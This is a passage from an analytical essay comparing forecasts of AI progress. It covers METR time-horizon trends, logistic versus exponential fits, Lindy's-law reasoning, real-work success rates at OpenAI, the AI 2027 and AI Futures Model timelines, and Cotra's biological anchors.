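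The logistic therefore had a lower error than METR's line on the measure it was fitted to minimise, whereas METR had fitted its line to minimise something else. The fitting method can make a large difference. In the same comparison, a more flexible exponential, which Ge and colleagues fitted by a third method, has an error of 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's plain exponential. Both curves are exponential, so the gap between their errors can't be evidence about whether growth is exponential.

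The authors concede most of this. They call the comparison unfair, note that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and say their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are rather than offer a rigorous one of their own. The version they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a less guarded title, which begins with *Position* and states that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially".

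### Several technologies multiplied together

The paper also has a reason for expecting a plateau, and this is more interesting than the fit. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more data and larger networks, and the other is the training that turns it into a reasoning model:

horizon = γ1 · base(d) · [1 + γ2 · reasoning(d)].

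Here d is the release date, γ1 and γ2 are constants, and each technology follows its own logistic curve. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The formula multiplies the two because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. In the fit, base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026.

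A theorem in the paper describes the product of several logistic curves with equal steepness and evenly spaced inflections. The product grows exponentially at first, keeps growing as the component technologies flatten one after another, and levels off only after the last has passed its inflection. Suppose three technologies each double capability every 12 months, so that together they double it every four months. When one flattens, the doubling time becomes six months, and when another flattens, it becomes 12. Someone looking only at the total would see growth throughout but couldn't directly tell how many technologies were still improving.

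Aviation followed roughly this pattern. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), which is partly a reply to the paper, uses the airspeed record as an example. Propellers gave way to turbojets and later to ramjets, each improving until it reached its limits. The record then stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

But the theorem predicts that doubling times will lengthen, whereas those METR measures have shortened from seven months to under four. Doubling times can shorten only if a new technology arrives, as reasoning did in 2024, and the fitted model accounts for this by switching on its reasoning term partway through. The forecast of a plateau therefore assumes that nothing comparable will arrive again. Ge and colleagues accept this, and leave the question of future breakthroughs to people who know the technology.

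### What later models scored

The single logistic predicts a ceiling below five and a quarter hours, which is easy to check. A logistic reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, which in this fit comes two months before GPT-5's release in August 2025. Given the reported error, the curve can't be more than about 20 minutes off for any one model. GPT-5 measured about 137 minutes, so the curve was at 157 minutes at most when it came out, and half the ceiling must be less than that.

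| Model | METR's 50% horizon | Multiple of the highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Best systems, November 2026 | about 40 hours | 7.6 |

Evidence against the forecast was available before the paper appeared. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but the model isn't among the paper's 15. METR added GPT-5.2 in the same week as the paper and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. Claude Opus 4.6 has a very wide confidence interval, but even the bottom of it, 5.3 hours, is slightly above the forecast's ceiling. METR's change of task suite in January doesn't explain the gap between the forecast and these results, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored just under five hours on both versions.

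The two-part curve did better for longer. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and was supposed to fall behind only after that. Starting from GPT-5 and doubling every seven months gives a time horizon of roughly seven hours on that date. The reasoning component was then near its inflection point, so it could at most double the total. The base-model component was long past its inflection point and could add less than another doubling. This puts the ceiling below 28 hours, and probably nearer 14. METR measured 40 hours in November, which is well above both figures, though a measurement that long could be off by a factor of two.

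Neither result rules out a logistic curve with a higher ceiling. Fitting the curve again to the November data would produce one, and the next few AI models would test it. But a method that always puts the ceiling just above the latest measurement can't predict the real one.

### How long a trend of unknown cause should last

Alexander puts the paper at the top of a list of forecasts that predicted a flattening too soon. In his other examples, the United Nations kept predicting that steep declines in birth rates would ease, and solar power forecasters kept expecting installations to level off, though they went on growing. He agrees that every exponential ends eventually, but says forecasters tend to place the end around the time they make the forecast.

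Alexander's list doesn't give a base rate, because he picked cases in which the trend flattened late. Nobody has counted them against cases like the airspeed record, where people who extrapolated the rise would have been wrong for decades.

For trends that nobody understands, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, which holds that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. He illustrates it with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect only the second to erupt within the hour. He dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote in May 2026, and gives a 22% chance that it will end within two years of then.

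The 22% follows from assuming that people observe a trend at a random moment in its life, so the fraction of its life already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If a seven-year-old trend ends within the next two years, more than 7/9 of its life has already passed, and the chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. In general, a trend of age a ends within the next y years with probability y/(a + y).

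That probability reaches one half when y equals a, so the median trend does last as long again. But Alexander words the rule as an average, and under this formula the average remaining life is infinite because a few trends last enormously long. The average equals the trend's current age only if very long-lived trends are rarer. The standard formula for that case, a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, raises the chance of an end within two years to 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

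The start date matters even more.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | The same, if the average remaining life equals the age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning took over image recognition | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| April 2024, the break in the ECI trend | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

Alexander himself counts from the last time a trend changed shape, which makes 2024 a better starting point than 2019. The choice affects the example of a 2,000-hour threshold, which an exponential with a 3.6-month doubling time reaches 20 months after November 2026. That doubling time comes from the faster period since 2024. The rule gives a 40% chance that the trend changes before the horizon reaches the threshold if we count from April 2024, and an 18% chance if we count from 2019.

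These figures cover any change of shape, including speed-ups like the one in 2024, so the chance of levelling off must be smaller than any of them. However, people notice trends after a run of striking growth, not at random, and it's hard to say which way this biases the estimate. The comparison with geysers is also imperfect, because a geyser doesn't need more water for each eruption than for all the earlier ones together, but seven more years of exponential growth in computing power would require multiplying it by the same huge factor again.

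Alexander offers the rule only for someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend, and he prefers a model of the cause where there is one. He asks anyone who predicts a plateau to supply such a model or explain why they reject the rule. Ge and colleagues supplied a model, but it lacked independent evidence that reasoning would run out in 2026.

### Success rates on real research work

A stronger sceptical argument does not depend on AI progress reaching a ceiling. Naam compares benchmark forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI, and finds that AI systems can reliably do only very short pieces of real work.

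He uses a success rate of 80%. He converts models' ECI scores into METR time horizons for the benchmark side of the comparison. For the same models, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of AI systems taking over AI research, the ratios are 111 and 114. The ratios are largest for the best model available on 1 September 2026. Its converted horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

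The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, because the two larger ratios may compare one company's best model with another company's daily work. METR's own measurements suggest an even smaller gap. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February. At the recent pace, this would have grown to around four hours by September, about 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an 18 November report on how its researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with nobody stepping in, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%.

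Fitting the type of curve METR uses to each pair of success rates gives a rough horizon for real work. The calculation below treats every task in a band as having the band's midpoint length (on a logarithmic scale).

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
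| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October value for 80% success is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. It has hardly changed since March, which fits his observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts would predict. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, doubling every five months. The same records can therefore show rapid progress or almost none, depending on the success rate used. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands.

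OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed over the period. Researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, which would raise success rates without any improvement in the models. Success rates also vary widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

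In an addendum, Naam discusses three replies: the ECI might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

The choice of the ECI can explain only part of the gap. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, so a 33-fold error in the horizon would require an ECI error of about 25 points. That is roughly the difference in score between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out 15 months apart.

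The reply about Anthropic is harder to check, because the company has published less than OpenAI. Anthropic showed METR internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers. A 33-fold lead would amount to five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Nothing public suggests a lead that long, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shares the top of the ECI with Claude Fable 5.2.

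Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. METR builds its tasks to be well specified, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed or to test an idea that can't work. If a fifth of tasks are impossible at every length, no system can reach 80% success, however capable it is. With the shape of curve that METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, having 10% of tasks impossible would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of 3, 15% by a factor of 10, and 17.5% by a factor of 32, which is nearly as large as Naam's ratio for OpenAI.

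At 50% success, having the same 17.5% of tasks be impossible would only halve the horizon. But the horizon is about 40 hours on METR's tasks, a level that Faisal attributes to OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra among others, and a little over two hours on OpenAI's delegated work. After allowing for impossible tasks, a factor of about nine remains. Some of it may come from how people measure task length. METR thinks its human times probably overstate how long the work would take an expert who does it every day, because they come from people new to each project. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take a contractor much longer. The rest is presumably due to the messiness that Naam has in mind.

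OpenAI's two reports differ in the same way. The earlier one, *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as the later one, announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were failing at about two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks delegated to them. Both can be true if most of the work researchers delegate is less well defined than the tasks OpenAI had in mind in September.

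### A ceiling, a slower pace or a lower starting point

Naam's ratios and the Pennsylvania paper support different claims, though people often cite them together as evidence that "AI is hitting a wall". In the formula for a crossing date, a claim that progress will stop is about the ceiling K, a claim that progress is slower on real work is about the doubling time D, and a claim that benchmarks overstate ability is about the starting level h0. The table applies each claim to the 2,000-hour threshold, using OpenAI's delegated tasks to represent real work.

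| Assumption | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's figures as they stand | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 20 |
| Slower pace | 40 hours | 5 months | 28 |
| Lower starting point | 2.2 hours | 3.6 months | 35 |
| Slower pace and lower starting point | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 49 |
| Ceiling below 2,000 hours | 40 hours | lengthens without limit | never |

The evidence for a lower starting point is good. Apart from the internal data, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. But a lower starting point on its own only causes a delay, which is 15 months even with an 18-fold overstatement.

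A slower pace on real work is plausible but less certain. The five-month doubling time comes from two sets of success rates and a changing mix of tasks. At 80% success the implied doubling time is 19 months, which would put reliable year-long projects about 20 years away, but two rough readings can't support a projection that long. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, but this doesn't show that capabilities are levelling off, because models can become more capable without speeding up a research programme. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly warns against equating delegated tasks with automated ones, or automated tasks with faster progress. He expects people to keep the work in between, which is hard to specify as a task.

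The internal data do not support a ceiling on progress. Success rates at OpenAI roughly doubled in seven months, and Naam describes progress at a high standard of reliability as slow but continuing.

Reliability matters because even rare errors add up over a long task. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, has an even chance of finishing 23 steps. At 98.5%, it has an even chance of finishing 46. On a chart of accuracy, this improvement looks like a curve nearing its ceiling, but it doubles the length of task the system can finish half the time. Ge and colleagues themselves cite research showing that shrinking gains in per-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in task length.

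Unreliability weakens some risk arguments more than others, depending on the harm. An AI system that runs a company's finances has to be right nearly every time, so the relevant measure is its 80% horizon on real work, or something stricter. Someone using AI to look for a way into a computer network can let it fail a hundred times, as long as it succeeds once and a program can confirm the success. In that case the benchmark figure may be the better guide, and a low success rate on delegated office work gives little reassurance.

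## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The best-known forecast to use METR's time horizons is the one behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then builds superintelligence, all during 2027. The authors chose 2027 because it was their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians were later because they also gave some weight to dates decades away. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which leaves about a one-in-five chance that events move faster.

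### A threshold and a bending trend

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the programming step would happen. Their threshold was a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. The system must also be efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

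Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median guess was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. They put the current doubling time at 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that doublings would slow down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

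The table shows when each curve crosses each threshold, starting in March 2025 and counting 2,000 hours as a working year. It leaves out their other adjustments.

| 80% horizon required | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's 80% range) | November 2033 | August 2028 |
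| Infinite | never | December 2028 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. This puts their dates more than two years apart on the exponential curve, but less than eight months apart on the superexponential. The superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months, so someone who accepts it hardly needs to know the threshold, which was the hardest number in the forecast to estimate.

Lifland and Jurkovic also added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. Finally, they allowed for AI speeding up research along the way. They did this for all three shapes, so even their "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. Both medians came out in 2027.

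A second method started from the date when AI systems would master the RE-Bench research problems. It then added guesses for the time needed to learn what the benchmark leaves out, such as handling very large codebases or working without ready-made tests. The median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for a group of professional forecasters. With factors outside both models included, the medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033.

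### Why doublings might get easier

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gives an informal argument for the superexponential in *Beyond The Last Horizon*. Mark Zuckerberg spent twenty years building Facebook using ordinary skills such as coding, raising money and hiring, plus "meta-skills" for learning new skills and deciding which to use. He never needed a special skill for twenty-year projects. An AI system that had picked up the meta-skills could take on projects of almost any length. Going from a one-year horizon to a 100,000-year horizon should then require fewer new skills than going from one second to one day, although both multiply the horizon by roughly 100,000.

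Another argument begins with an AI system that beats people at coding tasks of every length, and so has an infinite time horizon. If such a system is possible with a finite amount of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms), the horizon must reach infinity at that amount, which an exponential never does. Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this argument in a footnote in 2025 but doubted it, because METR grades absolute success, which might keep falling as tasks get longer. Lifland later endorsed it in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

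A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman coder needs only a horizon longer than one person could manage in a lifetime. That horizon is finite, so exponential growth can reach it. The objection seems right about the milestone, and the argument it challenges has another gap. Even if horizons eventually become infinite, they could grow exponentially until shortly before then. Lifland accepts that this is conceivable, though he expects the departure from exponential growth to be visible earlier.

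Lifland guesses that successive doublings of the time horizon start getting substantially easier at horizons of weeks to months. When he compared the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks, his intuitions implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave 30% per doubling, which would make the step from one to four years only about an eighth as hard as the step from one to four weeks. He doesn't regard this as strong evidence, and METR's measurements can't yet provide much either, since even the 50% horizon reached a working week only in November 2026.

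### titotal's objection

The pseudonymous physicist titotal argued that the model lacked both a strong conceptual justification and a good fit to past data. Many different curves fit the measured horizons, and titotal saw little reason to prefer the model's. The recent speed-up could be a blip or a shift to a faster exponential.

The AI Futures Project largely accepts the criticism of how it chose its curve. Lifland writes that the team spent little time considering different functions before publishing and used a simple one. He agrees that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up is not strong evidence for superexponential growth. He relies instead on the conceptual arguments for it, and now thinks the 45% probability assigned to it was too low.

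titotal also noticed that the starting horizon has no effect on the date when the curve reaches infinity. Lower it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, keep the other settings, and the curve still gets there in 45 months. Lifland replies that nobody should keep the other settings. If doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, a less capable system should start with a longer doubling time. On his version, halving today's horizon would delay every later date by five months, because the system would first have to make one extra, slower doubling.

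That fairly answers the nanosecond example, but the evidence for the curve is still missing. The 10% reduction was a judgment about how skills build on one another. For a reader who doesn't share that judgment, the exponential column of the table is the better one to use. Its dates are 16 months to five years later for the three finite thresholds.

titotal found an outright bug as well. The code overstated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, and fixing this moved the median by about nine months. Together with corrections from another critic and some of the team's own, Lifland's median for the time-horizon method went from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

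### The rebuilt model and its sensitivity

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecast with the *AI Futures Model*, which has three stages. AI first automates coding, then research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers. The first stage ends at the Automated Coder, when a company's coding AI is worth more to the company than its human engineers. This is an easier standard than the superhuman coder because it requires less speed and efficiency.

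With Lifland's median settings, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from smaller benefits from AI assistance before coding is fully automated. Revised parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about one more. The group says rebuilding the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

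The shape of the horizon curve still mattered a great deal. When Kokotajlo reran the model with his own settings but a pure exponential, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to four months, it arrived in 2030. A reader who set the curve to exponential on the project's website reported 2042 but didn't list the other settings, so that date is the result of one run and shouldn't be quoted as the model's general result for exponential growth.

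Part of the spread arises because "exponential" in this model means that each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed multiple of effective compute, not a fixed number of months. The model assumes that growth in computing power slows, so later doublings take longer. A run with slower doublings makes more of them in those later years. Kokotajlo had shortened his doubling time by only about a quarter, from 5.5 months, but this removed roughly half the wait.

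### Three ways to date one milestone

The threshold has changed too. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On an exponential with a four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the date forward by six months.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to date the milestone. One is based on AI company revenue, and the other, which they prefer, is based on how much AI speeds up coding.

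A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the coding method tracks the speed-up minus 1 and assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. If the speed-up is S today and the Automated Coder needs S*, with a doubling time of D months, the wait is

months = D·log2[(S* − 1)/(S − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The speed-up minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives the following dates.

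| Kokotajlo's inputs, with one change | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 21 | May 2028 |
| 32 needed instead of 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Speed-up of 4 now | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up of 1.04 now | 44 | April 2030 |

The threshold matters much less than it did with time horizons. Setting it to the full model's median of 32 adds less than four months. But the starting level is now a problem because estimates of it disagree, as the last two rows show. Anthropic's employees reported an average fourfold speed-up in an April survey, whereas a METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its result was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

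The doubling time also relies on employees' reports. The speed-up reported at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the speed-up minus 1 doubled about every two months. One unusually strong model accounted for part of the rise, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo points out that employees could exaggerate and still give the right doubling time, as long as their exaggeration wasn't growing. He chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

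In the revenue method, the forecasters estimate how revenue rises with capability and guess how much a leading company would be earning when it reached the milestone. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Any error in the guess carries over into the forecast, and revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a company devoting a larger share of its computing power to customers.

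Kokotajlo got similar dates from the three methods, which Lifland and colleagues called a somewhat encouraging sign. The agreement suggests that the measurements are sound, because METR's task scores, staff surveys and company accounts have different weaknesses, and a flaw in one is unlikely to appear in the other two.

The agreement is weaker evidence about the future, though, than three independent forecasts would be. The same models produced the longer horizons, the faster coding and much of the revenue. All three methods also rely on the same projections of computing power and research progress, so a slowdown in either would delay all three dates. Kokotajlo chose the threshold for each method himself, and he already had a view about the answer. He tried not to look at the results while choosing, but the thresholds are still one person's guesses and so aren't independent of each other.

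The forecasters' disagreements give a better idea of the uncertainty. In August, their all-things-considered medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance to dates after October 2070.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
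|---|---|---|
| April 2025, for a superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026, for an Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Within 16 months, both men had moved their forecasts about two years later and then back to roughly where they began. They moved later mostly because of corrections to the model, then earlier because of faster measured progress and, in Kokotajlo's case, a lower threshold. The rows after the first also use an easier milestone, so some of the return to earlier dates reflects the change of definition.

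*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions with what happened and found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, newer data had raised that figure to about 75%.

The average covers very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Time horizons advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation matching the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a curve that the team had published by mistake. Anyone who remembers the mistaken curve will think the forecast did worse on time horizons than the model behind it did.

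If progress stays at a fixed fraction of the scenario's pace, each event takes proportionally longer to arrive after publication. In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from December 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The assumption of a fixed fraction is another trend claim, and Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't fully accept it. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they put the period between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

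### The November forecast

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given an even chance of reaching the Automated Coder milestone before 2029. The Automated Coder is an easier milestone, so the forecast moved further than the dates suggest.

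The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with perhaps 80% of the extra speed due to AI. These figures imply that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the 80% is a guess and that the public report leaves out the evidence that growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration.

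Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and only some of them assume that progress will speed up further.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Further speed-up assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | no |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 | no |
| Self-reported speed-up of staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 | no |
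| Research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | yes, each point adds more than the last |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027 | yes, AI improves its own software |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 | yes, through automation |

The February date deserves the least weight. To get it, the team kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Even Kokotajlo's August settings had given that less than a 4% chance, so the remaining simulations are extreme cases. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May, made the forecast slower. The low probability of the first condition may mean that the model's structure is wrong, as well as its settings. The team looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

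The first three rows make a better case because none of them depends on a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger, though all three depend on the recent pace lasting. If progress fell to half speed now, the remaining wait would double, and the three methods would give dates between spring 2028 and early 2030. Half speed is roughly the pace that METR estimates for Anthropic before October 2025. So the 2027 date depends on an acceleration that is about a year old, even in the methods that assume no further acceleration.

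Other forecasters have changed their forecasts by different amounts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, the researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year, and many people remain sceptical.

### The milestone and its date under the four curves

Kokotajlo's coding inputs make it possible to test the Automated Coder without settling which time horizon it needs. The next table starts from a speed-up of 2 in August 2026 and shows when the speed-up reaches 20 under each curve. As in the formula, the curves apply to the speed-up minus 1.

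| Curve | Speed-up reaches 20 | Verdict on the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 5 months | May 2028 | holds |
| Logistic, speed-up levels off at 40 | October 2028 | holds with a changed date |
| Logistic, speed-up levels off at 22 | October 2029 | holds with a changed date |
| Logistic, speed-up levels off at 10 | never | fails |
| Piecewise, half speed after one year | March 2029 | holds with a changed date |
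| Stalled | never | fails |

The milestone is still reached on every curve except one that stalls or has a low ceiling. A 2027 date is much less robust. None of these curves reaches 20 by the end of that year, and a superexponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last would not reach it until February 2028. An Automated Coder in 2027 therefore requires either a higher speed-up today than Kokotajlo assumed in August or a steeper acceleration.

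The stronger claim, that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, holds on two of the three extrapolations that assume no further speed-up if the pace of progress stays constant. It fails on all three if progress immediately drops to half speed, and also if progress stalls. If progress follows a logistic curve, the claim can hold only if the ceiling is far enough above the milestone that growth doesn't slow noticeably within the next year.

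Any coding work that AI can't do limits how much AI can speed up coding. If AI did 90% of a programmer's work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, coding would become only ten times faster. A 20-fold speed-up requires that people be left with at most 5% of the work. The AI Futures Model rules out such a limit by assumption, because its curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate levels off above 100%. The assumption rests on the view that it is unrealistic for some important coding tasks to always need a person. A critic who wants to dispute whether the milestone will be reached, and not just when, would have to identify the remaining 5% and explain why AI systems won't learn to do it.

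## Forecasts built on computing power

The AI Futures Model's dates depend on how fast effective compute grows as AI companies add computing power and improve their algorithms. An older kind of forecast doesn't use time horizons. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system and when a company could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known example, the biological anchors report. She posted it in 2020 as a *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that many of its numbers were still in flux.

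### A threshold borrowed from biology

Cotra's threshold is the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a system, so she estimated the amount from six biological comparisons, or anchors.

| Anchor | What it counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
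| Human lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up, about 10^24 operations | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on examples that last seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples that last hours to days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples that last weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
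| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems computed while humans evolved, about 10^41 operations | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the brain, multiplied by 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. For the neural-network anchors, the total is the network's operations per second, times the seconds in each training example, times the number of examples. Making each example a thousand times longer therefore raises the threshold a thousandfold. The length of each example, called the "horizon", is how long a system must act before it learns whether it did well, which differs from METR's time horizon. The anchors' weights add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

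She then projected how much a company would spend on its largest training run, how far the price of computation would fall, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount of computation needed. These projections gave a date for crossing each possible threshold, and she used the thresholds' weights to turn the dates into probabilities. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, gives the resulting probability of transformative AI as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

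In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040, partly because she had somewhat lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson published an updated model that allowed for AI helping to improve itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

### What seventeen orders of magnitude cost in years

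The highest anchor is 10^17 times the lowest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that nobody can get good numbers by averaging guesses about a process they don't understand. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* develops his objection. Multiplying five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives an answer wrong by less than a factor of five, but only if every guess has some connection to the real quantity. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nerve cells have no obvious bearing on how much computation it takes to produce a human-level mind.

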